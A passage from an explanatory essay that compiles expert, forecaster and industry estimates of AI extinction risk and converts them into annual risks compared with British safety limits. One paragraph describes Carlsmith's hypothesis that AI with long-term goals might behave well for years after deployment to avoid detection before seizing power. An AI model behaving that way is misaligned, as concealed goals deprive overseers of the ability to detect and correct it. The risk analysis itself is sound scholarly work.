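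The third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The 661 answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Both are higher than for the general question, which is odd because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

Grace and colleagues also asked nearly all respondents (2,704) to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among several possible long-run effects on humanity. The median for "extremely bad" effects, with extinction as the example, was 5% and the mean was 9%. This figure is the hardest of the four to convert because it depends on that assumption, has no end date and covers a more loosely defined event.

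### Newer surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts has run that survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The answers from December 2024 came out in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, from 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the people contacted took part.

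The 10% median is double the 2023 figure if it comes from the general question, but unchanged from 2022 and 2023 if it comes from the question about losing control. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they cannot reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

The most useful recent figures for a conversion come from the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026, because they have end dates and are defined in terms of deaths. The institute asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, the same kind of event as in the 2022 tournament. It asked this separately for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for a world of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

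The panel's medians without either condition appear in insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Forecasters and condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no condition | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The institute describes this study as finding a fivefold increase in risk under rapid progress, while insider.gr describes a rough doubling. Both are right for 2100, since the 10% estimate under rapid progress is five times the estimate under slow progress and twice the estimate that assumes no particular pace. For 2030, the experts' estimate under rapid progress is about twelve times their estimate under slow progress.

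The 2026 experts gave a lower probability of catastrophe by 2100 than the 2022 experts, whose median for the same kind of catastrophe was 12%. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 hardly changed, but their figure for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though nearly half the period had passed without a catastrophe. The two panels had different members, so these changes do not show that anyone changed their mind.

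The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the general public. These estimates are of little use for a conversion, because an event could qualify without killing anyone.

The study by Saeri and colleagues has the same problem on a larger scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers, over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards, the average expert saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from each of 18 risks. The highest estimate in the published top five was 21.5%, for AI that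 has dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. With practical safeguards, the average estimate still exceeded 10% for five risks.

"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. The experts did not have to specify which kind of harm they expected, so their answers don't give a probability of a million deaths. Adding up the 24 percentages could count the same event twice, because the categories overlap. An engineered virus, for example, could come under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

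### Figures from people in the industry

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in protest at the risks the companies were taking. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%. This is one of the few industry estimates with both an outcome in which everyone dies and an end date.

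The estimate's time horizon changed in the retelling. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it. The first means about ten years and the second only three or four, so the second would make the yearly risk roughly three times as high.

Most of the older figures from prominent people have no end date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction and Elon Musk's estimate of a risk of up to 20%. In 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but he did not say how many people, if any, would die in that case.

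Hinton's number also varies with the source. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he told the BBC there was a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate as 50%, in a selection of estimates from Wikipedia's list. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The term has no fixed event or deadline, so a list of these estimates can put a chance of extinction next to a chance of disempowerment as if they measured the same thing.

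Two of the highest recent figures come from other researchers at the large AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no time horizon, according to *Will AI kill us all* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Converting Williams's estimate into an overall risk requires deciding how likely that condition is.

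Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a probability of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and Smartmania notes that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews can show that some people close to the technology hold these views, but not how common the views are among the companies' staff.

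### Answers from language models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk sent the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He repeated each query five times at every reasoning setting a model offered. The median estimate was 10.0%, and estimates from the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the researchers' range of 0% to 70%. The question has no end date and covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

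The models' close agreement is limited evidence because they learned from much of the same writing, which may include the surveys described above. They referred to surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers are probably an average of what humans have written, shaped by the companies' later training, rather than independent judgements.

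He also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This could mean that more capable models have some insight into what AI can do, but differences in training could equally explain it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. Until someone can, the 10.0% should not count as an additional estimate, because it probably repeats the human ones.

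## From a cumulative probability to a yearly rate

Converting one of these estimates requires its cumulative probability, its time horizon and an assumption about how the annual risk changes over time. The simplest assumption is that the annual risk stays the same.

### The formula

Let *P* be the cumulative probability, *T* the time horizon in years and *r* the annual risk. The chance that the first year passes without the event is 1 − *r*. Under the constant-rate assumption the second year carries the same risk, so the chance that both years pass without the event is (1 − *r*)². For *T* years it is (1 − *r*)^*T*. This must equal 1 − *P*, the chance that the event does not happen within the time horizon:

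(1 − *r*)^*T* = 1 − *P*.

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

For 10% over a century, we take the hundredth root of 0.9, which is about 0.99895. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.00105, or about 1 in 950 per year. The rough conversion, *P* divided by *T*, gave 1 in 1,000.

A 10% probability over the 24 years to the end of 2050 works out to an annual risk of 1 in 228, because the twenty-fourth root of 0.9 is about 0.99562.

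Under the constant-rate assumption, the yearly risk implied by an old forecast stays the same as years pass without a catastrophe. Ord gave his 10% for the century from 2020 to 2120, which works out to 1 in 950 per year. About six of those years have passed without a catastrophe, so the chance of one in the remaining 94 years is about 9.4%. Spreading the full 10% over those 94 years would give 1 in 893 per year, which is too high because a little of the 10% belonged to the years that have already passed.

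A mistake about the end date distorts the annual risk more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Ord's probabilities as if they ran only to 2100. Shortening his 100-year period by twenty years raises the annual risk from 1 in 950 to 1 in 760.

### When simple division is close enough

The table compares the two methods over a hundred years.

| Cumulative probability | Simple division | Exact formula | Exact result ÷ simple result |
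|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,950 | 1.005 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,950 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 950 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 449 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 145 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1 in 125 | 1 in 63 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1 in 105 | 1 in 34 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 15 | 6.7 |

For small probabilities, dividing *P* by the number of years gives a yearly rate that is too low by a fraction of about *P*/2, so a 10% probability gives an error of about 5%. The length of the time horizon hardly affects this error. Division is good enough up to a probability of about 20%, where the error is about a tenth, because forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by factors of ten or more. At 50% the error is too large to ignore.

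Division fails for large probabilities because *P*/*T* is the average chance, as seen from today, that the event happens in a particular calendar year, while annual risk is the chance for people who have reached that year safely. With a 50% probability over a century, the constant annual risk is 0.69%. Seen from today, the chance that the event happens in the first year is also 0.69%, but the chance that it happens in the hundredth year is only 0.35%, because there is about a 50% chance that it will already have happened by then. The average over all hundred years is 0.5%, which equals *P*/*T*. If the annual risk were 0.5%, the cumulative probability would be only 39%.

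Some well-known estimates are high enough for this to matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 50% from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; over 80% from AI researcher Dan Hendrycks; over 95% from writer Eliezer Yudkowsky; and 99.9% from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many such figures have no end date, so the table's hundred-year results only illustrate the arithmetic and do not represent these people's views.

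The error is just as large over a short period. A conditional probability of 70% within three years is attributed to Marcus Williams. Dividing it by three gives 23% per year, but three years at that rate compound to only 55%. The correct annual risk under his condition is 33%.

### The limits as cumulative probabilities

The formula also works in reverse. An annual risk *r* that stays the same for *T* years adds up to

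*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

This converts the regulatory limits into the kind of number forecasters give. The table's periods to 2050 and 2100 start at the end of 2026.

| Annual risk | Ten years | To the end of 2050 | To the end of 2100 | A hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 1.0% |
| Benchmark for new nuclear stations, 1 in 100,000 | 0.010% | 0.024% | 0.074% | 0.10% |
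| Lower limit, 1 in a million | 0.0010% | 0.0024% | 0.0074% | 0.010% |

A 1% chance of extinction over the next hundred years averages 1 in 10,000 per year for each person, which is the upper limit. To be broadly acceptable, the chance over the century would have to be no more than 0.01%. Among the long-range estimates described earlier, only Fodor's 0.0005% by 2120 is small enough. People who answer surveys in whole percentages can express a view this low only by answering zero, since the next answer up, 1%, is already at the upper limit over a century.

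The reverse calculation also helps with estimates that have no end date. Nobody can calculate an annual risk from such an estimate, but it is possible to calculate how long the time horizon would have to be for the average annual risk to fall to a given limit:

*T* = ln(1 − *P*) ÷ ln(1 − *r*).

An undated 10% probability would have to be spread over about 1,050 years for the average annual risk to fall to the upper limit. The period is about 510 years for 5% and 6,900 years for 50%. Few people who talk about a 10% chance of doom from AI are thinking as far ahead as the year 3080. If the event would kill everyone, the average annual risk is therefore very probably above the upper limit, whatever date the forecaster had in mind. However, an undated estimate can't be used directly as an estimate for the century. AI Impacts points out that a 5% chance within a hundred years implies at least a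 5% chance for all time, but the reverse does not hold.

### Annual risks for the dated estimates

The next table applies the formula to the main estimates that have an end date and no condition. The time horizon is the end year minus the year of the estimate, so it may be wrong by up to a year.

One estimate comes from Metaculus, a website where users forecast events. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the mean Metaculus forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

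The last column compares the annual risk with the upper limit, assuming the event kills everyone. The double dagger (‡) again marks events that include outcomes other than death.

| Estimate | Cumulative probability | Time horizon | Annual risk | Multiple of the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026: extinction | Over 10% | 10 years | Over 1 in 95 | Over 105 |
| Carlsmith, 2022 ‡ | Over 10% | 48 years | Over 1 in 460 | Over 22 |
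| AI researchers, 2023: mean ‡ | 14.4% | 100 years | 1 in 640 | 16 |
| Ord, 2020 ‡ | 10% | 100 years | 1 in 950 | 11 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 ‡ | 5% | 49 years | 1 in 960 | 10 |
| AI experts, 2026: over 10% of people die | 5% | 74 years | 1 in 1,440 | 6.9 |
| AI researchers, 2023: median ‡ | 5% | 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | 5.1 |
| Metaculus, 2026: extinction or near-extinction | 3% | 74 years | 1 in 2,430 | 4.1 |
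| AI experts, 2022: extinction | 3% | 78 years | 1 in 2,560 | 3.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2026: over 10% of people die | 2.4% | 74 years | 1 in 3,050 | 3.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction | 0.38% | 78 years | 1 in 20,500 | 0.5 |

Under this assumption, ten of the eleven estimates are above the upper limit, and all eleven are well above the lower one. The multiples overstate the risk of death from any event that some people would survive.

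Converting forecasts to yearly rates can shrink or widen the differences between them, because they cover different numbers of years. Carlsmith's first estimate was half of Ord's, but it covered about half as many years, so the annual risks are almost equal. Hubinger's percentage is close to Ord's, but it covers a single decade, so the annual risk is about ten times higher.

The table omits the 21.5% estimate from Saeri and colleagues (about 1 in 21 per year) because it is conditional and the harm it covers need not involve any deaths.

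### When the annual risk changes

These results all assume that the annual risk is constant. If it varies, the formula still gives an average, the constant annual risk that would produce the same total. At least one year's risk must equal or exceed this average, because otherwise the total would be smaller than *P*. So if the average is above the upper limit, at least one year is too, though the formula does not show which. Even if the average is below the limit, a few very dangerous years may exceed it.

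The 2022 tournament makes it possible to look inside the average, because participants forecast the chance of extinction by three dates. The dates were the end of 2030, the end of 2050 and the end of 2100, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which also draws on these forecasts. If *P*₁ is the cumulative probability at the start of a period of *n* years and *P*₂ is the cumulative probability at its end, the annual risk within the period is

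*r* = 1 − ((1 − *P*₂) ÷ (1 − *P*₁))^(1/*n*).

Dividing by 1 − *P*₁ removes the futures in which extinction has already happened. For example, the AI experts' median estimates were 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. Humanity survives to the end of 2050 in 0.989 ÷ 0.9998, or 98.92%, of the futures in which it is still alive at the end of 2030. The twentieth root of this is about 0.99946, so the annual risk is about 1 in 1,840.

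The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, as Hadshar notes, so the first period lasts about eight years. The results below use the medians for extinction caused by AI.

| Period | Superforecasters | Region | AI experts | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | Broadly acceptable | 1 in 40,000 | Tolerable |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | Tolerable | 1 in 1,840 | Intolerable |
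| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 14,300 | Tolerable | 1 in 2,580 | Intolerable |
| Average for the whole period | 1 in 20,500 | Tolerable | 1 in 2,560 | Intolerable |

Each group's forecast falls in two regions at different times. The experts' average annual risk is almost four times the upper limit, but the annual risk they forecast for the years up to 2030 is only a quarter of the limit. The superforecasters' average is even less informative about the near future, since it is nearly 400 times the risk they forecast for the first eight years. The experts' annual risk is highest between 2031 and 2050, while the superforecasters' keeps rising and is almost five times higher after 2050 than before.

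These figures are medians. The expert with the median answer for 2030 was probably not the one with the median answer for 2100, so there may be no participant who held the views in either column. The sudden increase in 2031 comes from the choice of dates. If the danger grows steadily, the yearly risk rises within each period, and the risk in 2030 is above the first period's average.

The newer forecasts are the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional results and the same panel's unconditional medians, which insider.gr reported. Together they let us calculate the annual risk that AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The first period starts in mid-2026 and lasts about four and a half years.

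| Period | Slow AI progress | No condition | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 450 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 490 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 930 |

In the experts' unconditional forecast, the annual risk changes little over the century, so assuming a constant rate barely distorts it. If AI progress is rapid, the annual risk is highest at the start and falls by half after 2050, while if progress is slow, it is highest in the middle period.

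In 2022 the experts' forecasts for the same kind of catastrophe implied a risk of 1 in 2,300 per year up to 2030 and 1 in 420 per year over the next two decades, more than a fivefold increase. The 2026 experts expected much less of a low-risk period before the danger rose. The change in panel members may explain some of this difference, but any argument from the 2022 forecasts that the risk before 2030 is small needs to account for the newer ones.

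### The average and the peak

Forecasts for three dates can still hide a short peak. Suppose the 10% chance of extinction over the next hundred years falls entirely within five of them. During those five years the annual risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 1 in 48. In the other 95 years it is zero. The average is still 1 in 950. (This assumes that the forecaster knows which five years they are, because uncertainty about the timing lowers the figure for any particular year.)

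The average is about ten times the upper limit, and the peak is over 200 times that limit. A regulator would call the risk intolerable based on either number, but only the peak shows how urgent the problem would be once the five years began.

With a smaller total, using the average instead of the peak can change whether the risk exceeds the upper limit. Yearly risk at the upper limit adds up to 0.05% over five years and 1% over a hundred. If the total is between these two values and falls within five years, the average is below the limit and the peak is above it. For example, a total of 0.5% has an average of about 1 in 20,000 per year and a peak of about 1 in 1,000. The 2022 superforecasters' 0.38% is in the same range. Their average is half the upper limit, but if the whole risk fell within five years, it would be over seven times the limit during that time.

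Even the figure for a peak year is an average over twelve months. The HSE's limits apply equally to a risk spread evenly across the year and one concentrated in a single afternoon, as long as the yearly total is the same. The dispute is about whether a regulator may average over periods much longer than a year.

### British rules on short periods of danger

The HSE's guidance allows some averaging. When a hazard rises and falls, assessors may use a time-weighted exposure for the hypothetical person. They may also need to add more hypothetical people, or assess "a slice of time" separately, so that a general figure does not hide a dangerous period. For ordinary precautions, the length of exposure makes no difference. In the HSE's example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine whose moving parts could injure someone, the guard must be there however briefly anyone uses the machine.

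The severity of the possible harm affects how much variation the HSE allows. In 2001 it had two kinds of limit for chemicals in workplace air. The first let exposure exceed the limit temporarily if the employer brought it back down as soon as reasonably practicable. The HSE set this kind only if foreseeable rises would not seriously harm anyone's health. The second kind, for more dangerous chemicals with no known safe level, did not allow exposure to exceed the limit at all. The HSE did not derive either kind from the 1 in 10,000 figure, but the distinction suggests that brief peaks are easier to excuse when the possible harm is minor than when it is as severe as extinction.

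The HSE accepts that some activities may enter the intolerable region for a short time, and gives the example of emergency services saving lives. In that case the danger already exists, and the rescuers take a risk to reduce it.

Averaging can mislead, as a problem on offshore platforms shows. Some platforms normally have no crew but need a refuge where visiting workers can shelter from a fire or explosion. Operators and their consultants had been calculating how often per year an accident would make the refuge unusable, multiplying this by the fraction of the year when people were aboard, and still calling the result "per year". HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)* tells inspectors to reject this calculation because it can mask an intolerable risk. If the yearly chance is 1 in 500 and people are aboard for a tenth of the year, the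 multiplied figure is 1 in 5,000. That is below the usual threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the refuge's yearly chance of becoming unusable is still 1 in 500.

The same guidance does allow operators to count exposure time when they calculate individual risk. A worker who spends nine-tenths of the year on land is safe from a fire on the platform during that time. Nobody would be away from a worldwide AI catastrophe, so a similar reduction would be unjustified, and any averaging would be only over calendar time.

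The nuclear regulator ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) covers this under the heading "time at risk". It allows periods of heightened risk if the operator properly assesses and justifies them, even if the risk would exceed the annual levels were it to continue for a full year. This does not apply to ordinary changes in risk from starting, stopping and maintaining a plant, which the operator's normal safety measures should already handle.

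A short duration may be part of the justification, particularly if there is a definite shutdown date, but it must not be the only argument. ONR also tells inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on numerical estimates or on averaging the risk over a longer period. An operator should not change how often it performs an activity just to make the annual figure look better. Inspectors should be wary of an operator that keeps extending a supposedly temporary period because the work needed to end it is unfinished.

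The operator also has to show what it will do during the dangerous period. ONR expects suitable controls, a way to reverse the situation or recover control if something goes wrong, and monitoring of whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. The monitoring could include a model that estimates the risk in real time. By the same standard, an AI developer who argued that its risk would last only a few years would need reliable ways to detect dangerous behaviour and shut the system down before the harm became irreversible.

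ONR does give time more weight for ageing plants. According to its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an operator may sometimes argue that an improvement is not worth making because the plant will soon close. ONR may accept this argument if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, but a short remaining life does not excuse an intolerable risk.

These rules support comparing the limits with the annual risk during the dangerous years. They allow some peaks in risk, and they come from a system in which a regulator can inspect the plant and talk to its operator. But a developer could not meet the nuclear standard simply by averaging the risk from five dangerous years over a hundred years.

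Looking at each period separately can also lead people to ignore a risk because it lies in the future. ONR wants operators of long projects to assess the whole period rather than one part of it, and to protect future generations as well as the present one. So the 2022 experts' low estimate of the risk before 2030 would not justify waiting until 2031 to act, especially if precautions for the 2030s take years to develop.

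### The case for averaging over a single transition

A serious argument against judging AI by its peak yearly risk is that humanity would go through the transition to advanced AI only once, whereas a power station creates a similar risk every year that it runs. If the transition goes well, people may have systems that they can control, and the risk may stay low from then on. The total chance of dying from AI is what matters to people who would live through the whole period, and a strict limit on the risk in the worst year could increase that total.

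A regulator who looks only at the peak yearly risk can choose the more dangerous option. Suppose humanity can develop AI in one of two ways. The fast way carries a 0.5% chance of extinction within five years and none after that. The slow way carries a 1 in 12,000 chance every year for a century. The fast way is at ten times the upper limit for five years, while the slow way never exceeds it. But the slow way's risk adds up to 0.83% over the century, so the fast way is safer overall.

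Nuclear decommissioning is a real example of this. Dismantling an old plant may mean breaking into its containment, which raises the risk for a time but leaves a safer site. ONR tells operators to compare this increase with the risk of doing nothing, and it typically rejects the temporary increase alone as a reason to delay the work. By analogy, a high but brief risk from AI could be acceptable if the alternative were a longer period of danger.

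The analogy is weaker than it looks because decommissioning removes an existing hazard, while advanced AI would mostly add one. AI could be comparable to decommissioning only if it removed other dangers large enough to offset the hazard it adds.

The 2022 superforecasters' medians give a rough idea of the size of those dangers. Their medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.074% from nuclear war, about 0.012% from natural and engineered diseases together, and 0.0043% from hazards that humans do not cause, such as asteroids. These add up to about 0.09%, less than a quarter of the 0.38% for AI. If preventing extinction were the only benefit, an AI system that removed all these dangers would still add more risk than it removed. The same superforecasters separately estimated a 1% chance of extinction from any cause, which leaves about 0.6% for causes other than AI. On that figure, accepting the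 risk from AI could be worthwhile, but only if AI removed most of the other risk, including risk from causes that the superforecasters did not name.

The argument also depends on the danger ending. In the example, the fast way is safer only because its risk stops after five years, and nobody can promise that for AI. If each new generation of systems brings a new dangerous period, the transition resembles the temporary peak in risk at a nuclear plant whose operator keeps extending that peak. Without a fixed end date, there is also no fixed period for averaging the risk, so anyone could bring a 10% risk under the upper limit by spreading it over 1,054 years.

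Averaging also combines the risks of different people. Those alive during the five dangerous years bear the whole risk, however low the average is, while many of those who would live in the safer century afterwards are not yet born. Averaging therefore conflicts with the equity principle behind the upper limit, and ONR asks operators to consider how a temporary risk falls on different groups.

The figure to compare with the limit is the annual risk during the years when people would face the danger. The total probability still matters, because a regulator who ignored it could make people less safe. A developer could cite it as a reason to permit a risk above the limit, but would have to show that the dangerous period would end and that a slower path would be worse.

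## What the estimates are conditional on

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk can be higher than the actual risk if it leaves out a way the catastrophe might not happen. Nobody might build the necessary AI, another disaster could come first, or people could take precautions that work. A short calculation can adjust the estimate for each possibility, but the adjustments change the yearly figure by very different amounts.

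### Whether and when advanced AI arrives

The simplest correction is to multiply a conditional estimate by the probability of its condition. Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, as he explained in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Someone who converted only the 20% would get a constant annual risk of 1 in 449 over a hundred years, instead of the 1 in 950 that corresponds to 10%.

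Strictly, the sum has a second term:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(arrival) × *P*(catastrophe if AI arrives) + *P*(no arrival) × *P*(catastrophe if it does not).

Most forecasters treat the second term as zero because they define the necessary AI broadly enough to cover nearly every route to disaster. The six premises of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* multiply to about 5% by 2070, but Carlsmith noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of them were false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, which would raise the annual risk from 1 in 960 to between 1 in 790 and 1 in 680.

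A single probability of arrival gives a total for the whole period but doesn't show which years are dangerous. For that, let *a*ₜ be the chance, as seen from today, that advanced AI arrives in year *t*, and let *c*ₜ be the chance of catastrophe if it arrives then. Adding up the years gives

*P* = *a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + … + *a*_T *c*_T.

If the catastrophe would follow within a year of arrival, each product *a*ₜ*c*ₜ is also the risk in that year.

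Two hypothetical forecasts, made at the end of 2026, both give a 90% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, regardless of when. They differ only on timing. The early forecast gives a 60% chance of arrival in the first ten years, 20% in the next twenty and 10% in the rest of the century. The late forecast gives 5%, 40% and 45% for the same periods.

| Period | Early forecast: chance of arrival per year | Early forecast: yearly risk | Late forecast: chance of arrival per year | Late forecast: yearly risk |
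|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2036 | 6% | 1 in 167 | 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2037 to 2056 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1 in 500 |
| 2057 to 2100 | 0.23% | 1 in 4,400 | 1.02% | 1 in 980 |

Both forecasts add up to a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the constant-rate assumption turns both into 1 in 785 per year. For 2027, though, the early forecaster's risk is twelve times the late forecaster's. (These are risks as seen from 2026. Dividing by the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet, as the definition of annual risk requires, raises them by less than a tenth.)

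If the catastrophe kills everyone, every entry in the table is above the upper limit. With a conditional risk of 10%, the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 in any year when advanced AI has more than a 0.1% chance of arriving. Someone who accepts the 10% can therefore argue that this year's risk is tolerable only if they are more than 99.9% sure that advanced AI will not arrive this year.

People in later years will also know whether the AI has arrived, unlike a forecaster in 2026. If it has not arrived by the start of 2037, the early forecaster's remaining 40% of probability covers everything that could still happen. The chance of arrival in 2037 is then 2.5% instead of 1%, and the risk is 1 in 400. If the AI arrived safely in 2033, the risk in this simple model is zero. The table's 1 in 1,000 is an average of those two situations, but anyone alive in 2037 would face a risk of either 1 in 400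 or zero.

Holding the conditional risk at 10% is the least realistic part of the example, because an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% for an arrival in the first ten years, 10% in the next twenty and 5% after that, the early forecaster's total would rise to 14.5% and the late forecaster's would fall to 7.25%. The early forecaster's risk for 2027 would double to 1 in 83.

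The catastrophe may also come after the arrival. Carlsmith thought that AI systems with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, because seizing power too soon would risk detection. A delay of five years would move all the risks in the table five years later. It would also make a year without catastrophe after arrival weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

### A young man's risk, calculated in 2022

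The pseudonymous writer AISafetyIsNotLongtermist used this method in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (4 July 2022) to estimate his own chance of dying because of AI. He was 23 and lived in the United Kingdom. He wanted to show that the danger matters to people alive today, whatever one thinks about future generations.

He took the chance of advanced AI arriving in each year from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He multiplied each of these by 7.9%, which is what remains of Carlsmith's estimate after leaving out the first premise, that such systems become possible and affordable (80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%). Adding up the thirty years to 2052 gave a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI, which implies that Cotra's forecast had a chance of arrival of about 47% by then. From British life tables he got a 5.3% chance of dying of anything else in the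 same period. AI's share of the total is therefore

3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%.

That is less than half, but the post's title is still true on these numbers. The author noted that no other single cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, so the largest could contribute at most about 1.3 percentage points.

The 41% is a share of the deaths that would happen before he turned 53, and he had a 91% chance of living to that age. Over a longer period, his chance of dying from something else rises towards 100%, while his chance of dying because of AI can never exceed 7.9%. Under the same assumptions, AI's share of his lifetime risk is therefore under 8%. The author acknowledged that looking only at early deaths had inflated the result.

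The reader nostalgebraist objected that if you consider only people who die young, any cause of death that strikes the young will look important. By that method, being hit by a bus matters more than Alzheimer's disease. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist replied that early deaths really are worse, since a young man who avoids the bus may gain sixty years, while an old man who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else. That gives a young person good reason to care about the 3.7%, but the 41% still doesn't measure how large the risk is. If both probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the share would still be 41%, and the yearly risk from AI would be about 1 in 800,000, close to the lower limit.

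For a comparison with the HSE's limits, the useful number is the 3.7%. Over thirty years it gives

1 − (1 − 0.037)^(1/30) = 0.126%,

or about 1 in 800 per year. That is between twelve and thirteen times the upper limit, if every such catastrophe kills everyone, as the author assumed. The 5.3% from other causes averages 1 in 550 per year.

The 7.9% was arguably out of date when the author used it, because Carlsmith had raised his total to over 10% two months earlier. If Carlsmith raised only his estimate of how dangerous the systems would be, and not of how likely they were to arrive, the conditional risk was at least 15%. The thirty-year risk would then be over 7%, and AI would account for more than half of the author's chance of an early death. The author's own guesses were higher, with a conditional risk of 25% and an even chance that the systems would arrive by 2040. Those guesses imply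 a risk of at least 12.5% by 2052, or more than 1 in 225 per year.

### Whether something else comes first

An estimate of AI risk may also assume that no other disaster strikes first. Removing this assumption makes little difference. Ord puts the risk from all hazards at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 7.4% for everything else if the hazards are independent. If his 10% for AI had assumed no other disasters, and both risks were constant over the century, it would fall only to about 9.6%, because roughly half of the other disasters would come too late to prevent the AI catastrophe. Even a 50% chance of some other disaster would lower it only to 7.3%.

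In this example, the annual risk stays at 1 in 950 throughout the century. It is the risk to people who are alive at the start of each year, so earlier deaths from other causes do not lower it.

A disaster that most people survive, such as a war that destroyed the world's chip factories, could still delay advanced AI by decades. A forecaster should account for such disasters in each year's probability that advanced AI arrives, and should not subtract them again.

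A person can also die of ordinary illness or an accident before an AI catastrophe. Nostalgebraist noticed that the 2022 calculation counted some AI deaths in futures where the author had already died of another cause. The correction is small here because a 23-year-old man is unlikely to die of other causes in the next thirty years. Even if all those deaths came before the AI arrived, the 3.7% would fall only to 3.5% and the share to 40%. For a man of 80, the same correction would remove most of the risk over thirty years, but again none of the risk this year.

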